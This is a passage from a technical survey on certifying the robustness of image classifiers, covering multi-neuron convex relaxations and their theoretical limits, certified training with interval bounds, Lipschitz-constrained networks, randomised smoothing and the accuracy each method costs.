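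Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, returned to relaxing groups of neurons jointly and made the computation much faster. Their method splits a group's inputs by sign, then adds the outputs back one at a time and merges pairs of cases with an approximate convex hull. For triples it was on average 200 times as fast as the exact computation and only slightly less tight. They used the time saved to handle many more groups, which may overlap, and found that many triples worked better than a few larger groups.

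The next table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method certified. Both digit networks were trained normally, and the photograph network was trained on adversarial images.

| Method | Digits, 5 layers of 100, ε = 0.026 | Digits, 8 layers of 200, ε = 0.015 | Photographs, small convolutional network, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly (same bounds as CROWN) | 160 | 259 | 359 |
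| Linear program with triangles | 201 | 307 | 373 |
| Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, backward pass | 279 | 392 | 390 |
| Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, linear program | 429 | 528 | 398 |
| Singh and colleagues, k-ReLU | 441 | 506 | 399 |
| Müller and colleagues, PRIMA | 510 | 624 | 446 |
| Images that an attack could not flip | 842 | 911 | 482 |

On the deeper digit network, the backward pass of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues took 57 seconds per image and certified 392 images, while the triangle program took 47 minutes and certified 307. One good inequality per neuron therefore worked better than the whole set of triangles. PRIMA's lead is partly due to the small exact programs it also solves on the digit networks to tighten the neurons' bounds.

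Müller and colleagues also applied PRIMA to sigmoid and tanh networks, where it certified 14 to 34 more images out of 100 than DeepPoly. On a steering network with over 100,000 neurons, PRIMA narrowed the certified range of steering angles at ε = 2/255 from 19.6° to 16.5°.

Even so, on the smaller digit network PRIMA left 332 of the 842 unflipped images undecided. An attack may have missed some failures among them, but relaxations accounted for much of the gap on such networks. Larger groups of neurons would help but would take much more computation. Two later theorems address whether any group size would be enough.

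### No network for the maximum

Changing the network instead of the relaxation might avoid the barrier, since many networks compute the same function and the triangle relaxation might be exact on one of them. Baader and colleagues showed that this often works for functions of a single input. For every such function that is convex and made of finitely many straight pieces, some network has exact triangle bounds on every interval.

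Even with two inputs, no finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) has exact triangle bounds on every box. This is striking because the maximum is convex and never falls when an input rises. Its largest value on a box is always at the top corner, so evaluating that one point is enough to find it.

The proof reduces every possible network to the one in the two-input example:

1. A finite network cuts the plane into finitely many pieces. Somewhere on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ there is a point with a small square around it in which neurons switch only on the diagonal, if at all.
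2. Inside that square, the input of every switching neuron is a function of z = x₁ − x₂ that changes sign at z = 0. Any weighted sum of ReLUs of multiples of z equals γz + α·ReLU(z) for some numbers γ and α, and the triangle bounds of this shorter form are at least as tight.
3. Applying this layer by layer shrinks the network to a linear function plus α·ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Only x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has this form and computes the maximum.
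4. On the unit square, its triangle bound is 1.5 instead of 1. On a square with side h around a point of the diagonal, the bound is too high by h/2. The original network's bound is at least as loose.

The words "on every box" are essential, because exact bounds are easy to arrange for one known box. If s is the score in the two-input example, then 1 − ReLU(1 − s) equals s on the unit square, and its last ReLU caps the output at 1, so the triangle bound there is exactly 1. On the smaller square where both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, the last ReLU is stable and has no effect, and the bound is 0.75 instead of the exact 0.5.

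The theorem also concerns exact bounds only. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any error tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box. Such networks may be hard to construct.

### A point that no input reaches

This theorem does not hold for the relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, because that relaxation is exact for x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on every box. In an ICLR 2026 paper, Mao and colleagues asked whether joint relaxations are always exact given enough resources. They studied the tightest convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time, which takes the convex hull of each layer's inputs and outputs together, over the set computed for the previous layer. k-ReLU and PRIMA are looser versions of this relaxation.

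Their counterexample has two inputs between −1 and 1:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
score = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the hidden layers have two and four neurons. If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If one is 0, the other can reach 2, since the inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) give (2, 0) and (0, 2). The reachable points (u₁, u₂) therefore form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2).

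On the triangle, the score is 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On a spike, one of the two numbers is 0, which alone contributes 1 to the score. The true minimum score is therefore 1, attained at the input (−1, 0). If the threshold is 0.5 and the correct answer is yes, no input can flip the answer.

The relaxation cannot prove this, because any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the score is 0. The relaxation's lower bound on the score is therefore at most 0, and since ReLU outputs are never negative, it is exactly 0.

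The relaxation has already accepted the midpoint, (1, 1), so the constraints on the later layers cannot exclude it. To be sound, they must hold for every point accepted so far. Mao and colleagues generalize this to any split of the network into a first part and a second part. The layerwise lower bound is never higher than the minimum of the second part over the convex hull of the first part's outputs.

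The error can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying the score by 100 raises the true minimum to 100 and leaves the bound at 0. Because this also widens the score's true range, Mao and colleagues constructed another family of networks, in which the true range has a width of at most 1 and the relaxation's range is arbitrarily wide. A counterexample also exists with only one input variable. As x runs from −1 to 1, the pair (ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x)) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 1). The midpoint of the two ends, (1, 0.5), is not on this path, and the relaxation underestimates the minimum of a score that measures the distance to it.

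### Why wider windows do not help

In the counterexample, a single convex hull over the whole network would be exact. Mao and colleagues therefore considered relaxations that compute the joint convex hull of every r consecutive layers and let r grow with the network's depth L.

Their theorem holds for every fraction α below 1, every error T, and every input region that is a convex polytope with more than one point. For each choice, even α = 0.99, there is a network of some depth L on which convex hulls over windows of αL layers give a minimum at least T too low, and another on which they give a maximum at least T too high. When α = 1, the window covers the whole network and the bounds are exact.

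The proof inserts extra layers between the first part of the network, which computes u₁ and u₂, and the second part, which computes the score. These layers only copy u₁ and u₂, so the function stays the same. Once there are more copying layers than a window can span, no window contains pieces of both parts. The constraints can then pass on only a convex set of values for (u₁, u₂). That set contains the midpoint, so the bound is 0 again.

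Mao and colleagues count weights and ReLUs as separate layers. By that count, the counterexample has five layers and the padded network needs 6/(1 − α) layers. For α = 0.9, the padded network has 60 layers, 55 of which only copy their input, while a window covers 54.

A verifier could recognise and delete such copying layers, so the padded network poses no practical problem, but the theorem concerns what holds for all networks. The NP-hardness results already implied that no polynomial-time relaxation is always exact unless P = NP. The padding argument does not depend on assuming P ≠ NP, and it applies even to relaxations that are infeasible to compute. Mao and colleagues extend it to the other common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh.

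### Ways back to exact bounds

Mao and colleagues also show that a joint relaxation can give the exact bound in the two-input example. The hidden layer has two neurons. One computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the other passes x₂ through unchanged. k-ReLU groups only unstable neurons, and this layer has just one, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the score. Bounding ReLU(x₁ − x₂) jointly with x₂ yields ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, so the score is at most 1, which is exact. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive the same inequality from the neuron's inputs.

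The joint inequality also stops the bound from growing with depth. In the ten-level network that computes the maximum of 1,024 inputs, the triangle bound was about 58. With the joint inequality, both numbers entering each comparison lie between 0 and 1, so the output does too, and the bound stays at 1 at every level.

Mao and colleagues offer two remedies for general networks. One is to rewrite the network. They state that for every network and every fixed input region, some other network computes the same outputs on that region and has exact layerwise bounds. Their proof adds neurons that copy the inputs through every hidden layer. However, this construction does not fix their own counterexample. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) average to (−1, 0), and their u values average to (1, 1). The copied input (−1, 0) and the u values (1, 1) together satisfy every layerwise constraint, so the bound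 is still 0.

The clipping trick from the unit square proves the rewriting theorem, because two extra ReLUs at the end of a network can cut off its output at its true minimum and maximum. But building this network requires knowing those two values beforehand. The trick also makes even interval bounds exact, so the theorem does not separate joint relaxations from one-neuron relaxations. The maximum function does separate them if the bounds must be exact on every box.

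The other remedy is to partition the input region into convex polytopes that each remain a convex polytope after every layer. Taking the convex hull of the set a piece reaches then adds no points, so the layerwise relaxation is exact on every piece. In the counterexample, cutting along the lines where u₁ and u₂ switch on gives such a partition. Since a network is linear on the region belonging to one on/off pattern, a joint relaxation never needs more pieces than there are patterns.

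Splitting may need far fewer pieces than there are activation patterns. A network that computes the maximum of d inputs by comparing them one after another has 2^(d − 1) patterns, and a joint relaxation needs a single piece. With triangle bounds, d pieces are enough if the program splits the last neuron first and works backward. When that neuron is off, the score is the last input, which is at most 1, and when it is on, the problem is the same with one input fewer. Mao and colleagues say that splitting with triangle bounds needs all 2^(d − 1) pieces, which is right if the program splits the neurons in order from the first comparison.

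They also state that one-neuron relaxations need at least one piece per pattern on every network, which is too strong. The triangle relaxation is exact with one piece for a single ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, although the neuron has two patterns.

A certificate is also easier to get than an exact bound. In the two-input example, interval bounds on a finite partition into boxes never give exactly 1, because the bound on the box at the corner (1, 1) is always slightly above 1. With the threshold at 1.1, an 11 by 11 grid is enough for a certificate, since the worst bound on any square is 1 + 1/11, or about 1.09.

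### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to intervals, CROWN, the triangle program, k-ReLU, PRIMA and the relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, all of which build their constraints from one layer or a few neighbouring ones. Mao and colleagues state their conclusion more broadly, describing a "universal convex barrier" and saying that their result essentially rules out complete verifiers based on any convex relaxation alone.

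Taken literally, that claim is too strong, as their own case α = 1 shows. The convex hull of the whole network's graph is a convex relaxation that gives exact bounds. The obstacle is that computing this hull is no easier than solving the original verification problem.

The padding argument does not apply to the second SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues. Its matrix couples the neurons of all layers at once, so no number of copying layers can separate the two parts. Salman and colleagues had also left this SDP outside their framework.

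The SDP still fails on the counterexample. Take the tables of products for the inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), where (u₁, u₂) is (2, 0) and (0, 2) respectively, and set all four neurons of the last hidden layer to 0 in both. The average of the two tables has no negative eigenvalues, and it satisfies the first-layer constraints because each table does. It also satisfies the last-layer constraints, because u₁ and u₂ each average 1, so each of the four neurons has an average input of 0 and may output 0. The score is then 0, and so is the SDP's lower bound.

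The broader wording therefore holds for this SDP, which was already known to be loose on the two-input example, but it does not follow from the theorem. The theorem also leaves open how well other relaxations that span the whole network can do. One family adds linear constraints that link neurons in distant layers. Mao and colleagues class it as a looser version of the full hull and outside the scope of their theorem.

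### Joint bounds in practice

Mao and colleagues conclude that a complete verifier should use relaxations as a subroutine and split any cases the relaxations leave undecided. They suggest bounding the pieces with joint relaxations, and cite earlier work in which computing joint bounds before splitting gave better results overall.

The main drawback of joint bounds is still their running time. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes using one-neuron bounds for the whole network and computing joint bounds only for a small subset of neurons chosen by a heuristic. This gets past the one-neuron barrier in less time than computing joint bounds everywhere.

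Researchers have so far used joint relaxations only to check trained networks. To train certifiable networks, they use one-neuron bounds, mostly intervals, which are the loosest.

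## Changing the classifier so that it can be certified, 2018 to 2026

The ceilings on convex relaxations apply to networks that are already trained. A developer who can still choose the weights can instead look for a network on which a quickly computed bound is tight. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness and certifiability as separate properties, and a useful classifier needs both. A network may keep the same output under every change in the ball even though no method can prove it in reasonable time. A linear classifier is always easy to certify, but its safe radius may be tiny.

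Since 2018, researchers have used three main methods to make classifiers certifiable. They train the network on an upper bound of its worst-case loss, cap the rate at which its score can change, or replace its answer with a majority vote of its answers on noisy copies of the input.

### Training on a bound

For a yes/no classifier with margin m, a standard training loss is log(1 + e^m), which rises with the margin. Adversarial training evaluates this loss at the largest margin an attack has found, while certified training evaluates it at an upper bound on the margin over the whole input region, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If this loss bound is below log 2, about 0.69, the margin bound is negative and the training example is certified.

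The two-input example, with one weight made adjustable, shows how this changes a network. Let the score be x₂ + w · ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with the threshold still at 1.1. The true maximum on the unit square is 1 for every w between 0 and 1. The upper bound is 1 + w with intervals and 1 + w/2 with triangles. To certify the square, interval training must push w below 0.1, while triangle training only needs w below 0.2.

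Suppose the training data also include the input (6, 0), for which the right answer is yes. With w below 0.1, this input's score is under 0.6, so the classifier gets it wrong. With w = 0.19, the score is 1.14 and the triangle bound on the square is 1.095, so the classifier gets both the input and the square right. Tighter bounds distort the network less, so one would expect them to produce better classifiers.

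In practice, training with the loosest bounds has worked best. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places interval bounds at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods. Gowal and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2018. It takes little compute, but it fails if it starts at the full perturbation radius. Interval bounds usually widen with every layer, so a deep untrained network starts with extremely wide bounds, and the easiest way to narrow them is to shrink the weights until the network gives the same answer for every input.

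Gowal and colleagues therefore raised ε gradually from zero. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe this ramp-up as lasting hundreds of epochs, where an epoch is one pass over the training images. During the ramp-up the loss is

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the interval bound)

and κ starts at 1 and falls. The network first learns the task and then learns to make its answers provable. In 2021, Shi and colleagues found starting weights that keep the early intervals small, which shortened the ramp-up.

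### Why loose bounds train better networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training*, by Jovanović and colleagues, identified two properties of a bound besides tightness that affect training: whether it changes continuously with the weights, and how sharply it reacts to a small change in them.

The CROWN bound can jump because the slope of its lower line switches between 0 and 1 when the neuron's range is centred on zero. Take the score x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + b), where b is a trainable constant, on the box where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.7. Suppose the correct answer is yes, so that training needs a high lower bound. At b = 0.001 the slope is 1 and the bound is 0.401, which is exact. At b = −0.001 the slope is 0 and the bound drops to 0.2, although the true minimum has only moved to 0.399. The gradient that training follows does not reflect this drop. The interval bound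 is loose but does not jump, and equals 0.2 at both values of b.

Small changes in the weights cause a separate problem for tighter relaxations. The lines at each neuron depend on limits that come from the lines at earlier neurons, so one step in the weights changes all of these at once, and the bound may end up far from the value estimated from the gradient. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, likewise attributes the success of the loosest relaxations to their relative smoothness and continuity.

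It probably also matters that the network can adapt to the bound during training. If all weights are non-negative, every neuron rises with every input, so all neurons peak at the same corner of the input box and interval bounds are exact. Interval training doesn't have to make every weight non-negative, but it can move the weights towards patterns for which interval bounds are nearly exact. The network loses accuracy by adapting to a loose bound in this way.

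Some evidence suggests that the obstacle is the training process, not the tight bounds themselves. Balauca and colleagues reported in 2025 that tight relaxations become usable for training when the loss is averaged over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out its jumps. The paradox is also weaker at small radii. Kaulen and colleagues retuned CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that uses intervals for the hidden neurons and a CROWN pass for the output, then shifts towards pure intervals as ε grows during training. On CIFAR-10, the best settings ended with almost pure intervals at ε = 8/255 but kept more of the CROWN bound at ε = 2/255.

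### Mixing attacks and bounds

Adversarial training underestimates the worst case and interval training overestimates it, so newer methods aim for an estimate between the two. In the two-input example with w = 1, an attack finds the true worst margin of −0.1, while the interval bound is 0.9.

CC-IBP trains on a weighted average of these two margins. With a weight of 0.05 on the interval bound, the average is −0.05. The example is then nearly settled under the loss, so training changes w only slightly. MTL-IBP averages the two losses instead of the margins. SABR computes intervals on a small box around the attack's result. If the attack ends at the corner (1, 1) and the box has a side of 0.05, the interval bound on the score is 1.05 instead of 2.

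These mixed losses can lie below the true worst-case loss, so a low value no longer proves robustness. This is harmless if someone certifies the finished network with a sound method, usually a complete verifier that splits hard cases. A single parameter moves each method from pure adversarial training to pure interval training. De Palma and colleagues found in 2024 that covering this range, which they call expressivity, is crucial for good results.

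In 2026, De Palma added a teacher to CC-IBP, a network of the same shape trained on attacked images. While the student trains on the mixed loss, an extra loss term pulls the values in its last hidden layer towards the teacher's. The table gives the student's average over six runs and the results of one teacher, in percent. "Under attack" means accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at the same ε. De Palma measured the teachers' certified accuracy on only the first 500 test images, because verifying a teacher takes a long time.

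| Images, ℓ∞ radius | Student: clean | Under attack | Certified | Teacher: clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 43.86 | 32.30 | 27.61 | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels (1,000 classes), 1/255 | 28.62 | 18.35 | 14.12 | 40.30 | 25.34 | 0.0 |

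The two CIFAR-10 networks from the 2026 verification competition have slightly higher certified accuracy, by 1.6 points at the smaller radius and 0.4 at the larger.

At 8/255, the student's certified accuracy is within 1.4 points of its accuracy under attack, so a better verifier could add at most 1.4 points, and any larger gain has to come from training. The teacher resists more attacks than the student, but a modern verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified none of the 500 images.

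At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues found that all methods performed similarly, with only marginal improvement since interval training began. Earlier papers usually compared one hand-picked configuration per method, although each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead ran an automatic search with 300 trials per method and benchmark and compared the whole range of trade-offs. At smaller radii the newer methods are clearly ahead, with SABR tending to give the best clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy.

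They also found that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test images. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, every method's results were worse across the whole range. Published certified accuracies are still proven for those test images, but they overstate how well the same recipe would do on new ones.

### Limiting how fast the score can change

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value never changes by more than L times the distance moved. If the score is g away from the threshold, an attacker has to move the input by at least g/L to reach it. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore

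radius = |score − threshold| / L

and computing it takes one run of the network. With more than two classes, the gap between the two highest scores takes the place of g, and the radius has an additional √2 in the denominator when L applies to the whole vector of scores.

In the two-input example, the score at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5, which is 0.6 below the threshold. The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) is (1, 0) or (0, 1), so L = 1 and the radius is 0.6. This radius is exact, since (1.1, 0.5) is 0.6 away and reaches the threshold.

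Finding L is difficult. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a quick upper bound on L for the whole network. For a matrix, the constant is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) first computes the pair (x₁ − x₂, x₂), which can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 1.618. Adding the two values at the end can multiply a change by up to another √2. The product is about 2.29, so the certified radius falls from 0.6 to 0.26. Each additional layer can reduce the radius further.

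A different network computes the same function with no loss in the certificate. Its activation sorts each pair of values, which never increases the distance between two inputs, and the network then takes the larger value. Each step has Lipschitz constant 1, so the product of the constants is 1 and the certificate is again 0.6.

Many designs follow this pattern and use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A matrix that merely avoids stretching could also shrink some directions, and then the true L would lie below the bound. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint:

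- *In the loss.* Parseval networks (2017) add the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero when W is orthogonal. Training only brings W close to orthogonal, so the constant is not strictly guaranteed.
- *In the layer.* The network stores unconstrained numbers and converts them into an orthogonal matrix whenever it runs. The Cayley transform, one of the conversions in the review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, turns a matrix B with Bᵀ = −B into (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹. For instance, the matrix with rows (0, −2) and (2, 0) becomes a rotation by 90 degrees.
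- *In the optimiser.* The weights start out orthogonal, and each training step moves them along the set of orthogonal matrices.

Training also has to make the gap g large, or the certificates will be valid but useless. A common loss subtracts from the gap the largest change an attacker could cause, which is Lε for a single score, and counts the example as a success only if the answer is still right.

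Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network with a constrained one on a single CIFAR-10 photograph. Although the ordinary network's score for the correct class leads by 10.2, changing the image by about 0.07 is enough to erase that lead. The constrained network's answer is certified within a radius of about 0.24.

### Two billion parameters

For years these networks mostly stayed below 32 million parameters, because converting matrices to orthogonal ones took a lot of computation and making the networks larger helped little. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses an optimiser whose updates keep the weight matrices orthogonal. Each update multiplies a weight matrix X by exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A. The result stays orthogonal because exp(A)ᵀ exp(A) = exp(−A) exp(A) = I. Large models train with small steps, so A is small, and the first three terms of the series for exp(A), I + A + A²/2,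 are often accurate enough. Once per epoch, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

Hu and colleagues also dropped convolutions, the layers that combine neighbouring pixels. They proved that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may flip its sign. Their network therefore shifts some of its channels by one position, which needs no parameters, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

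The largest version has about 2 billion parameters. The certified accuracies in the table are for ℓ2 balls, in percent.

| Images | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with extra generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100, with extra generated images | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
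| ImageNet, trained for radius 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for radius 1 | 2 billion | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

Accuracy under any attack at a given radius must lie between the certified accuracy and the clean accuracy. For CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, it is between 81.7% and 92.7%.

Size alone does not explain these results. On ImageNet at radius 36/255, a 2025 network with 86 million parameters, trained with generated images, had reached 40.7% certified accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter network, trained without them, scored only half a point higher. At radius 1 the gain was larger, from 14.2% for the best earlier constrained network in the comparison to 22.4% for the new one.

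The ℓ2 figures cover different regions from the ℓ∞ figures for interval training, so although they look much better, the two can't be compared directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an ℓ2 change of length 36/255, spread evenly, moves each number by only 0.65 of a brightness step. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 contains changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 2/255 · √3072, about 111/255. The CIFAR-10 network in the table certifies 55.8% of images at 108/255, so it must certify slightly fewer over the ℓ∞ ball. Interval training certifies 66% over that ball, but its clean accuracy is about nine points lower.

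The approach is hard to apply to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so there is no limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### A majority vote under noise

Randomised smoothing leaves the network alone and certifies a different classifier built around it. To classify x, one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input number, runs the network, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier gives the answer that comes up most often. Let p be the probability of that answer under noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that, with two possible answers, the majority cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

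radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius about 0.64. A 99% majority gives 1.16.

The proof works for any network because it considers the worst one with the same p:

1. An attacker shifts the input by a vector δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. Among all networks that give the answer with probability p at x, the one that suffers most from the shift is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.
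3. For this classifier, the probability of the answer after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the Euclidean length of δ.
4. This stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The result is closely related to the Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any network. The vote changes when Φ⁻¹(p) reaches 0, so dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives the same certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p).

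Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so a program estimates it by sampling. It counts the votes and uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to find a value that p exceeds with confidence 1 − α, where α is typically 0.001. The 99.9% confidence refers to the random noise samples. If one certifies 10,000 images this way, the bound will be too high for at most ten of them on average, and only those certificates can be wrong. When the bound is correct, no attack within the radius can change the majority, so α is not the fraction of attacks that succeed. Rerunning a failed certification until it succeeds invalidates this confidence.

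The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the test at α = 0.001 shows only that p exceeds 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the limit is 3.2σ. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with up to 100,000 samples each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image.

### Choosing the noise

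σ is hard to choose because too much or too little noise reduces the radius that can be certified, as the two-input classifier shows. At the centre of the square, the classifier answers no if both noisy inputs stay below 1.1. With σ = 0.5 this happens with probability 0.78, and the radius is 0.39. With σ = 0.25 the probability is 0.98 and the radius is 0.53. With σ = 0.1 nearly every noisy copy gets a no, but the radius certified from 100,000 samples cannot exceed 0.38.

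The best σ differs from image to image, but it can't be chosen separately for each image without further proof, because the standard proof assumes the same σ at every point in the ball. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that σ only needs to be constant locally. Their method uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that this choice is constant within some radius. A second smoothed classifier then uses that σ to classify the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities add, so each classifier gets half of α. The method takes about 60% more computation. On CIFAR-10, it certified 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% more images at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1 than earlier methods with varying noise. These are relative gains, as are those on ImageNet, which were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

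The largest improvement on big images came from removing the noise that smoothing adds before classifying the image. A diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures by removing noise, does this, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that pretrained models are enough. They certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 83%, and 54% at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 77%. The smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack would therefore be between 71% and 83% at radius 0.5, and between 54% and 77% at radius 1. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the same method with a classifier that scores 88.6% on unaltered images, so the noise lowers accuracy by about 6 points at the smaller radius and 12 at the larger.

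At radius 1 on ImageNet, denoising's 54% is more than twice the 22.4% of the largest Lipschitz-constrained network, but the constrained network needs only one run per image and its guarantee is not statistical. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), an older method that trains the classifier on attacks against its smoothed version still beats denoising on CIFAR-10 at radii below 0.5, though methods without a denoiser lose accuracy faster at larger radii.

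### Why the guarantee fades for ℓ∞ changes

If each of d inputs changes by at most ε, the whole change can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d. An ℓ2 ball of radius r therefore contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d. For r = 0.64, the ℓ∞ radius is about 2.9 brightness steps on a CIFAR-10 image, where √d is about 55. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, which has 150,528 input numbers, √d is about 388 and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.42 of a step.

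A better conversion would not remove this loss. One possible base classifier averages all the inputs and compares the average with a threshold. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, moving every input by 0.64/√d is enough to flip its majority vote. A certificate based only on p must also hold for this classifier, so it cannot guarantee the output against larger changes to every input.

Other kinds of noise do not help much either. If the noise is independent for each input number, averaging d of them shrinks it by a factor of √d, but does not shrink a shift of ε applied to all of them. With σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, the averaged noise is typically about 0.0013 from zero, while a shift of 8/255 is 24 times as large. A classifier that uses all the pixels can therefore detect the shift, even though the noise hides it from one that uses only a few. To certify against shifts of size ε, the noise must grow in proportion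 to ε√d. Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that this requirement applies to almost every input number and to any noise distribution that protects every possible base classifier.

For ε = 8/255 on ImageNet, the required ℓ2 radius is 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies got the same answer, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

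### The price in accuracy

Many developers would consider this a bad trade-off. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified networks correctly classify 55% to 57% of unaltered photographs, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network. They also resist known attacks less well than networks trained on attacks. De Palma's attack-trained teacher is 41.6% accurate under attack, compared with 36.8% for its certified student, and its clean accuracy is 23 points higher. Brau and colleagues put the record accuracy under attack for attack-trained networks at 74%, about twice the best certified accuracy at the same radius. The guarantee that certified networks offer in return covers only a ball around each input, and real attackers may not stay inside it.

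The attack-trained network is probably more robust, although nobody can prove it. Its 74% is not a guarantee, and defences with impressive figures have been broken before, but that alone does not explain a gap of nearly 40 points. AutoAttack was built to expose such failures, and adversarial training has held up since 2018.

The accuracy lost to certification depends on the size and shape of the certified region. The Lipschitz-constrained network with 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has 81.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and denoised smoothing has 83% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. These losses are small enough to make certification worth considering. The loss is greatest for large ℓ∞ balls, where smoothing fails and interval training has stopped improving. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at ε =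 8/255, because Lipschitz-based designs are known to do better on that benchmark.

Some of the lost accuracy also comes from poor tuning and small training sets. At ε = 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues raised the clean accuracy of CROWN-IBP nearly 6 points above the best published result just by tuning its settings properly. De Palma's teacher network added about 2 points of clean accuracy on three of the four benchmarks without lowering certified accuracy. Generated images raise the certified accuracy of Lipschitz-constrained networks by up to 8 points, but Brau and colleagues expect this gain to run out, since it grows only with the logarithm of the number of images. Attack-trained networks face similar limits. The network that reached 74% used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ operations, and its designers estimated that reaching the plateau near 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations.

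A certified classifier can also decline to answer. A design called GloRo adds an extra class that the network outputs exactly when certification fails, so the system can pass the input to a person or a slower check. This is most useful when many inputs can be certified. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, only about 35% of images would be both correctly classified and certified, and some misclassified images would also be certified.

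## Branch and bound on graphics processors, 2020 to 2026

Training can narrow the relaxation gap, but many of the certified accuracies above also relied on verifiers that split the hard cases. Once a verifier fixes an unstable neuron as on or off, the neuron is linear and adds no relaxation error. Branch and bound uses this to split a loosely bounded problem into two tighter ones, and repeats the process until every case is resolved.

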